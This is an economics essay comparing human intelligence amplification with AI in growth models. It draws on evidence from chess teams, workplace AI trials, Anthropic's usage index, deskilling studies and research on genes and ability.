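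The equation may understate the effect of amplifying humans because it treats ability and numbers as interchangeable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that two teams doing the same work produce little more than one, so extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work. Making one researcher twice as able creates no such duplication. If λ is 0.5 for numbers but ability has its full effect, doubling ability raises technology by 59 per cent instead of 26. But AI can gain in the same way, because developers can build larger systems as well as more of them.

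The value of one third may also be too low. As the share of people who do research has grown, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen, which makes adding researchers look less useful than it is. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that corrects for this and puts the ratio at about three fifths. Doubling ability would then raise technology by 52 per cent, and if the number of AI researchers grew by 40 per cent a year, growth would rise towards 24 per cent. AI developers can avoid the fall in average ability by copying their best model.

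In some fields, ideas hardly get harder to find. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it, and AI software efficiency has grown slightly faster than the number of AI researchers. When efficiency grows faster than the number of researchers, research that feeds back into itself can produce explosive growth. Amplifying chip designers' ability would also be very valuable, since doubling it once would eventually make chips 32 times as efficient.

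These predictions assume that ideas get harder to find. If they don't, a single rise in ability raises the growth rate forever, as Hanushek and Woessmann's estimates for test scores imply. But the number of researchers has multiplied over the past century while growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant, which is hard to reconcile with that view unless something else limits growth. One possible limit is that experiments have to be done one after another. In that case research has a maximum speed, and a million AI researchers or a generation of geniuses could do little more than approach it.

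### Workers that an economy can build

The number of virtual researchers can keep growing by 40 per cent a year only if the supply of computers to run them keeps growing too. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers, if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. That stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. Information-processing equipment still accounted for less than 2 per cent of American output, so it had room to grow, but further growth would eventually require people to build factories and power stations. The burst of growth from automated research could therefore fade if production still needed people.

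Trammell and Korinek and Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same test for whether it would fade. Let α be the exponent on capital in production, which today is about one third. If machines do all the research, growth keeps accelerating when

λ/β + α > 1.

With today's figures the sum is about 0.67, so automating research alone isn't enough. If machines also do all the production work, and land and other natural resources account for the remaining 5 per cent of production, α rises to 0.95 and the sum to about 1.28. Even without any feedback into research, technology that improves by 1 per cent a year in the same model supports annual growth of 1.5 per cent when α is one third and 20 per cent when it is 0.95.

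Amplified humans cannot pass this test however able they are, because an economy can't invest its profits in more adults. It did something similar for most of history, when food supply limited the population. More output then led to more people, who produced more ideas, and growth slowly accelerated. Erdil and Besiroglu say this process ended around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Enhancement would not restart it unless enhanced people also chose to have many more children as they got richer.

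Digital workers might be cheap to add. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that hardware to match a brain's computing power would cost about $15,000 per worker. With perfect software and current hardware prices, economic growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if people saved at least a fifth of their income, as they do in many countries. They still put the odds of such growth this century at about even, because regulation, energy shortages or slow automation might prevent it.

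### Weak links

The test above assumes that people are unnecessary. In many models, a few remaining human tasks can hold back everything else. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to superintelligence. In one of its examples, an AI improves itself at a rate that rises with its own ability. If its ability starts out growing by 10 per cent a year, and the growth rate rises with the square root of ability, ability becomes infinite after twenty years. Output need not become infinite too, because producing things also takes physical work.

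Suppose cognitive and physical work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the laboratory example used to define that term. Unlimited cognitive work then only doubles output, whether AI or amplified humans supply it.

Weak links limit both routes and also narrow the gap between them. In this example, doubling cognitive work raises output by 33 per cent, so people who were twice as productive at thinking would achieve a third of the largest gain a superintelligence could produce. A 6 per cent increase in cognitive work, roughly what six IQ points might bring, would raise output by about 3 per cent.

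Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If a share *s* of spending goes on certain tasks, and machines become infinitely good at them, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of the American economy and usually set σ at 0.3.

| Elasticity (σ) | If *s* is one third | If *s* is one half |
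|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

These figures hold everything else fixed. To estimate what happens over time, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They found that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth since then. People seem to have improved very little. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than one from 1950.

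The measurements are shaky because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, not 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, income growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Either way, growth accelerates slowly at first, because output depends on the tasks that people still do. These dates come from a draft of 29 March 2026 that they label preliminary. Eighteen days earlier, Coey (2026) had quoted a previous draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In that draft, output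 was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

One of Jones and Tonetti's cases is unusually favourable to intelligence amplification. If machines can never do, say, 5 per cent of tasks, automating the rest multiplies output by 20 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, so amplification would set the pace of growth. How much it could help depends on what those tasks are. Jones and Tonetti mention negotiating a delicate deal, which a more intelligent person might do better, but also calming a patient with dementia through the night and playing professional sport.

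Charles Jones, who co-wrote both papers (and is not the Garett Jones of the "hive mind"), gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Amplified researchers could do those tasks better in the meantime.

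### What the weak-link model leaves out

Coey calls Jones and Tonetti's account of the past very reasonable but doubts that we can learn much about AI from it. In their model, new ideas improve every task in the same general way, but firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task was holding them back. The model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. It assumes that workers are people whose numbers grow slowly, though AI agents in software engineering increasingly resemble workers that a company can add at will. Finally, its estimates of how research responds to effort come from decades in which only people did research.

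Coey also objects that in the model, either a person or a machine does each task, never both together. A computer can take a task away from an analyst but can't make her better at a task she keeps, so the model excludes amplification by external tools by assumption. If tools do improve people's work on the tasks that hold the economy back, growth could speed up well before machines take over those tasks. Coey admits that listing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

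### When extra intelligence stops helping

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu argue that intelligence "saturates", meaning that extra intelligence can raise output only so far. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which moves and changes things, and an intelligence sector, which works out how to do so well. A smarter controller can reduce the waste in a car factory, but once there is no waste left, only more machines will produce more cars. Similarly, better teaching materials help a class only as far as the teacher and the room allow.

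The two sectors also grow at very different speeds. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the stock of ordinary capital in America has grown by 3.4 per cent a year. The price of industrial robots took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. Intelligence therefore becomes cheap and abundant while physical capacity remains scarce. In their simulation, if AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise while intelligence work is being automated and then level off. If the amount of AI is fixed, wages rise at first and then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs.

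Their evidence includes findings about human intelligence, so it bears on both routes. In an American study, the psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140, and many had unremarkable careers. He had tested and turned away two boys who later won Nobel prizes. They also cite studies showing that each researcher's contribution to growth has been falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, and that computers and communications never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth.

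Terman's results are weak evidence that intelligence stops helping. They show that IQ scores predict achievement poorly among very bright children, which could just as well mean that the test missed what matters. The falling productivity of research is better explained by ideas getting harder to find, which the research equation already includes. The evidence from computers is stronger, since computing power increased many thousandfold and growth barely changed.

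Saturation also depends on physical capacity staying much the same while intelligence grows. Aghion and colleagues considered a superintelligence that invents better robots, materials and power stations. If it could improve physical work without limit, output would explode. They doubted that it could. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, partly because the laws of thermodynamics limit them. Aghion and colleagues also suggested that AI might improve research ability without changing how many discoveries are left to find, and amplified humans may face the same shortage. But part of the difficulty is that people take longer and longer to reach the frontier of a field, and both AI and amplified humans could learn faster.

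### Automating faster than the bottlenecks bind

Weak links delay an explosion only while they last. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where discoveries in each sector help the others. For example, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. In the model, growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

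In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Automating research was enough here because the ratio seems to be above 1 in software, whereas it was not enough in the two-part test above at the average ratio of one third. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as machines took over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

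Jones and Tonetti agree with Davidson and colleagues that an explosion follows once machines have taken over the last weak link. They disagree mainly about how soon that will happen. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950, a rate that halves the human share in about 35 years. Even in the computer industry, where the rate was just over 4 per cent, halving took about 17 years. A model predicts a slow acceleration if it is fitted to that history and a fast one if it is fitted to recent AI. The history covers far more of the economy, but recent AI is better evidence about research tasks, which matter most to the feedback.

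Incentives could slow research even where machines can do the work. An inventor profits only until somebody invents something better, so faster research shortens the time each invention is profitable. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find that a little AI in research can encourage firms to combine ideas from distant fields, because it makes those fields easier to understand. Beyond a certain level of automation, rivals catch up so quickly that firms switch to safer, incremental projects. Knowledge may still grow faster overall, since small improvements come more often. The same pressure would apply if firms sped up research by employing amplified humans.

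### Human and machine thinking as one input

Most of these models represent human ability and machines separately. The economist Jakub Growiec's hardware–software framework instead groups inputs by what they do. Muscles and machines that do physical work count as hardware, while human thinking and computer code that supply the instructions count as software. Amplified humans and AI therefore both add to software, and both need hardware to carry out their instructions.

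The two sources of software grow differently, because developers can copy code but not brains. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that as long as machines cannot do some essential thinking, people and machines complement each other, and human thinking limits growth. Once machines can do all of it, people and machines become substitutes. Growth could then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 per cent a year. They assume that energy and other equipment will keep up.

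A simple example shows what amplification could do after that change. Suppose people supply 99 units of thinking and machines supply 1, the two are interchangeable, and the machines' contribution grows by 25 per cent a year. The machines overtake the people after about 21 years. If enhancement doubled everybody's ability at the start, which might take a gain of 70 IQ points, the machines would overtake them after about 24 years, three years later.

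Before the change, the same doubling could be worth much more, because human thinking would still be the scarce part of the input. In this framework, the value of amplification depends on how long machines remain unable to do some essential thinking. This favours tools that can help soon over enhanced children, who would first have to grow up.

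## Whether AI in use extends human work or replaces it

Studies of people who work with AI give some idea of how long machines will need human thinking. A person and a machine can outdo either alone as long as the person catches some of the machine's mistakes. Once the machine makes hardly any mistakes a person could catch, the person only slows it down, as happened in chess after a period when teams of people and machines did better than either alone.

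### Chess

When Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, programs could already beat almost every human player. He thought few people had studied how a player might use a program's strength to produce even better chess. He expected mixed tournaments to help intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI.

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer during the games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The computers probably improved both men's play, but they made one of Kasparov's rarest skills much less valuable.

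In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. According to Kasparov, human–computer teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. They were good at getting the programs to examine a position, comparing the answers and deciding where to look deeper. Kasparov concluded that weak players could beat strong ones if they had a better method.

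This advantage had disappeared by about the mid-2010s, when a leading chess program was generally as good alone as with a human partner. Organisers held few large freestyle tournaments after that, so nobody can date the change exactly. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which knew only the rules and had learned by playing against itself, won a 100-game match against the leading program, Stockfish, without losing a game. Stockfish relied on years of human advice about how to judge a position.

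People remained useful in chess for more than a decade after a machine first beat the world champion. In other kinds of work, that period could be longer or shorter. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and nobody has to decide which game is worth playing. A manager has to decide what the company should attempt, and may not find out for years whether the decision was right.

### When a team beats its better member

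*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was stronger, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from a single study illustrate the difference. The AI was equally accurate at both, and people saw its prediction before they decided:

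| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Always picking the right partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were unrelated. In principle, people could have improved on the AI at both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the AI is wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference across the experiments.

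These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because most tested AI far weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, then as AI improves, more tasks will become like spotting fake reviews, where adding a human makes the results worse. But about 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. For tasks such as writing or drawing, humans and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations, although that gain could be due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a human nor an AI could do alone, which may be where amplification matters most.

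People can also help even when they are less accurate than the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and machines made different mistakes that tended to cancel out.

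A simple vote shows how good the people need to be. Suppose two doctors and an AI vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI is right with probability *p* and each doctor with probability *q*, the majority is right more often than the AI alone when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > √(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

For the vote to be more accurate than the AI alone, each doctor must be right more than 75 per cent of the time if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than about 91 per cent if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. People can improve on a machine that is considerably better than they are, but they must be more accurate themselves as the machine becomes more accurate. A vote also avoids the problem with the hotel reviews, because nobody has to judge when to trust the AI.

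### Trials at work

Most workplace studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. They can show that AI makes workers more productive, but not that the workers improve on what the AI would do alone.

The best-known example is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. The gain was about 30 per cent for the least skilled agents, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The tool was trained on past conversations and seems to have passed the best agents' habits on to everybody else.

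The agents could edit or ignore each suggestion, so the suggestions augmented their work. Since then, many companies have begun to let AI answer customers by itself. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automated customer service, such as help with payments and bills, was common among businesses that build its Claude models into their software. So the same kind of work can move from augmentation to automation within a few years.

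The first result for software developers was very different. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected it to save them time, and still believed afterwards that it had.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. In an update, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an average time saving of 6 per cent, and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected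 AI to shorten substantially.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because developers kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had done this, and one participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. If, for example, AI saved 4 per cent of the time on the tasks developers submitted but would have halved the time on the fifth of their work they held back, the true average saving would be about 13 per cent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some developers who disliked working without AI.

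Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed and value can differ because AI encourages people to do things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day but gain very little from it.

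Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold, but could examine the public work of only two. It concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. The median worker also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when AI was slowing developers down in METR's first trial. That trial studied different people, but the mismatch is a good reason to doubt self-reports.

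### When human attention is the bottleneck

Anthropic is a more extreme case, since its employees use AI far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, and each sales representative closed more deals. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring better people doesn't fully explain the increase. But they may have adopted the tools just when they had more work to do.

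People are now the slow part of this system. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so if that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Many instead build tools to summarise and monitor the agents' work. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions at the company occur because an agent is waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

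This arrangement resembles the weak links in growth models, and Anthropic's managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy when they hire. But a company that loses so much time waiting for people has a strong incentive to stop consulting them.

In January, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, argued that human direction and oversight are especially valuable on complex tasks, because Claude struggles most with them. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that this need for people could keep them employed or limit how much AI raises productivity; both could happen at once.

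### What people delegate

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, which classifies large samples of Claude conversations. The company counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, with or without asking for corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or asks for feedback on their own work.

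*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that when businesses used Claude through the API, which lets their software call it directly, 77 per cent of use was automation and 12 per cent was augmentation. In the chat app, the split was about even, but the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little discussion had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months.

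That trend did not continue in the chat app. According to the trade publication PPC Land, augmentation accounted for 52 per cent of chats in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026. Automation through the API fell sharply over the same period, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the workflows were classified. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one separately.

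The chat figures also miss work that people have moved to other products. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, its tool for office tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but one human instruction in Claude Code. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code, and the gap remained when both products used the same model. A product's design therefore affects how much thinking its users do. This gives some support to the idea of designing "pro-worker" AI.

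Higher-paid work seems to involve more human effort as well as more AI. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 34% more per turn and users took 53% more turns than in conversations about tasks from the worst-paid third. The March edition also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and revised more, and their conversations were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. However, Claude judged the success, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

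Neither category of the index matches IA exactly. A programmer who hands an AI twenty small tasks and combines the results may have done all the difficult thinking, but the index records twenty cases of automation. A student who asks for an explanation and forgets it at once counts as augmentation. The index is stronger evidence of how people divide up their tasks than of whether they are thinking better.

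### Young workers

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, employment should fall in the jobs where it can do most of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP for firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it still rose by about 4 per cent.

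Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them at a higher rate.

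Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to test whether AI's effect on employment depends on how people use it. Among the youngest workers, employment fell most in occupations where Claude users tended to automate tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly used Claude to complement their own work. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use. Economists would expect this pattern if automation replaces beginners and other uses make experience more valuable.

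The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Exposed jobs also employ more graduates. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates halves this difference. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. AI could still be a cause, because the adjustment for education would remove part of its effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

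Other evidence suggests that AI is affecting hiring more than dismissals. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but less hiring. The companies often got the most value from AI by reorganising jobs around it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported McCrory's finding that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others. This comparison may leave out people who never get a first job in an occupation.

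### Better work or better workers

To find out whether AI has made someone more capable, researchers have to see what remains without it.

Software failures in the customer-support study provided an accidental test of how agents performed without the tool. Agents who had used it for some time still resolved problems faster during these failures than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, so the tool amplified their own abilities as well as their output.

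*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found the opposite. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers worked on tasks using an unfamiliar software library, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. AI users who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the difference would last.

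Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after it. The doctors may have come to rely on AI to spot adenomas. But the study did not assign patients at random, so those examined before and after may have differed.

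AI can also hide a lack of skill during one part of a job. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a Harvard study of 78 people who used AI on work outside their own field. Everyone came up with ideas equally well, but in carrying out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the field did 13 per cent worse than specialists.

People's own reports are more encouraging, but they are weak evidence about skill. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely as others to say so. Anthropic concedes that skills can erode even while people believe they are learning.

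AI can change whom beginners learn from even if it does not weaken anyone's existing skills. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models experts who pass on tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down, only to the juniors who work beside them. In the model, a junior eventually becomes as skilled as her mentor.

For example, suppose a project needs one expert and four juniors, and only four juniors are available. One expert produces 100 units per project and the other produces 60. The better expert hires all four juniors, so the weaker one produces nothing. Output is 100, and all four juniors later become as good as the better expert.

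Now a machine takes over half of the juniors' work, so a project needs only two of them. The best expert keeps two, and the weaker expert can hire the others. Output rises to 160 and nobody loses a job, but the average skill of the next generation is 80 instead of 100. The best methods spread more slowly, and in Ide's full model this can reduce long-run growth enough to outweigh the immediate gain.

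The two juniors who work for the weaker expert would pay to learn from the better one. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a bank cannot seize knowledge if they fail to repay. They can offer only their labour, which the machine has made less useful, so the better expert has too little reason to keep them.

The loss can be avoided if AI also saves the best expert enough time to run two projects. She can then employ all four juniors again, and output reaches 200. New tasks that need juniors would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but nobody has yet tracked which mentors young workers end up with. Some Anthropic engineers told the company's researchers that they worked less with colleagues as they worked more with AI, which could slow learning even in offices that still hire beginners.

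### An algorithm and an ordinary week's work

Two cases from November 2026 show how differently AI can perform at research. One concerns minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need electricity. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that always finds the cheapest connections without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network.

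Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method on 23 November. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result. This use of AI is close to Ashby's original amplifier, but it is not IA in the narrower sense, because the machine did most of the creative work.

In the other case, Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye judged the results by the standards they apply to human work, and in October the two best models averaged 65 per cent (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models Hong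 tested in November met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

The same model that supplied the main ideas for the algorithm therefore fell well short at a research group's ordinary work. One reason is that the algorithm addressed a famous, precisely defined problem. Nobody had to decide whether it was worth solving, and experts could check the answer step by step. Epoch's tasks depend more on judging what matters. On those tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

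The two cases also differ in how success is counted. A single solution to a famous problem makes news however many attempts failed, whereas Epoch's average includes the failures. A low success rate may be good enough for an open problem in mathematics, because a thousand wrong proofs waste only computing time and the work of rejecting them, but it is not good enough for an employer who needs a reliable report every week.

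In Epoch's tests, the models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, so running them many times and letting them choose the best result would not solve the problem. Epoch still needs a person to make that choice.

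## How much economists have studied each route

Economists have studied AI far more than deliberate attempts to make people more intelligent. They have written a lot about what ability is worth, but almost nothing about how raising it deliberately would affect an economy. Nobody seems to have counted the papers on each subject, so the grades below are judgements. They rely mainly on survey articles, because anyone writing a survey has to say what the field covers and what the survey leaves out.

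| Body of work | Grade | What economists have mostly asked |
|---|---|---|
| AI as automation | Large | Which tasks machines take over, and what happens to wages |
| AI as augmentation | Large | How much more people produce when they use AI |
| Transformative AI and explosive growth | Small, but growing fast | Whether growth speeds up once machines can do almost all work |
| Returns to ability | Large | How pay and national growth vary with test scores |
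| Genetics of economic outcomes | Small, but growing | How inherited differences affect schooling, income and wealth |
| Macroeconomic effects of deliberate enhancement | Missing, apart from some theory about cloning | Who would pay for it, and what it would do to inequality |
| Models in which IA and AI compete or combine | Small for tools, missing for biological enhancement | Whether AI does more for output by working alone or by helping people |

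### Surveys of work on AI

Trammell and Korinek trace the task model to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira, so economists had more than twenty years of theory about automation before ChatGPT. They also cite many recent studies of how AI affects productivity gaps between workers. AI widened the gaps among debaters and among entrepreneurs in developing countries, but narrowed them in coding, customer service, writing, product design, advertising and legal analysis.

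Such studies usually measure what people produce with AI, and few test whether using it improves how well they think without it. Economists have therefore studied augmentation, as they define it, much more than intelligence amplification. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026), a very broad essay, discusses AI as capital, labour, infrastructure and human capital, but the human capital it covers is skill at using AI, and it leaves out the idea of raising general ability.

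Work on transformative AI is much newer. Trammell and Korinek write that economists have only recently begun to explore it in earnest. They mention a 2013 overview of singularity models by Sandberg, who also co-wrote the 2011 chapter on cognitive enhancement. The overview was written before mainstream economists took up the subject, and most of the models in it did not include an account of how AI would fit into standard economics.

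Most models of AI and growth deal with production rather than research, which leaves a gap in this young literature. Trammell and Korinek think this is partly because economists understand production better, and partly because automation used to affect mainly low-skilled work. The second reason no longer holds. They cite a study which found that, among 11 groups of jobs, scientists and researchers were the most exposed to AI.

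The outline of their survey covers automating production, automating research and automating both, followed by inequality and existential risk. It doesn't mention human enhancement, and this omission affects at least one of their arguments. They accept that new tasks have helped to keep people in work, but they expect this to end because people have a finite set of capabilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do any new task. This argument assumes that human capabilities are fixed. Enhancement would raise the level that machines have to match, which could delay the point when new tasks stop keeping people in work, but probably not prevent it if machines kept improving faster than people.

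### Ability and genes

Economists have made many estimates of the returns to ability, using data on pay, lead exposure and national test scores. Almost all of this research compares people within the present range of human ability.

The genetics of economic outcomes is a smaller field, in which economists work alongside geneticists and psychologists. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues wrote in *Social-Science Genomics* (2024) that applications in mainstream economics "are beginning to emerge". Cheap genetic data made the field possible. Reading a human genome cost many millions of dollars in the early 2000s and costs a few hundred now, and one British database holds genetic data on about 500,000 people. The best polygenic score for education explains about 15 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry, but scores often predict much less well for people of other ancestries.

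Benjamin and colleagues describe seven applications in economics. They leave evolution and economic growth to an earlier review by Ashraf and Galor. They also list, but do not address, some new economic questions that polygenic scores raise, including the use of scores to select embryos and the effects on insurance markets and personalised medicine. Three of them had written about embryo selection elsewhere with other colleagues, but the group left it out to keep the review focused.

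When economists write about genes, they explain existing differences between people. Rustichini, Iacono and colleagues (2023), in *Educational Attainment and Intergenerational Mobility*, added genetic inheritance to a standard model of how parents invest in their children. Using data on twins and their parents, they found that a person's genetic score affected their income about half as much as their parents' income did, mostly through intelligence. Yang, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *The DNA of Enterprise*, estimate that genetic differences linked to education and risk tolerance explain about 28 per cent of the persistence between generations in their model of entrepreneurship and wealth.

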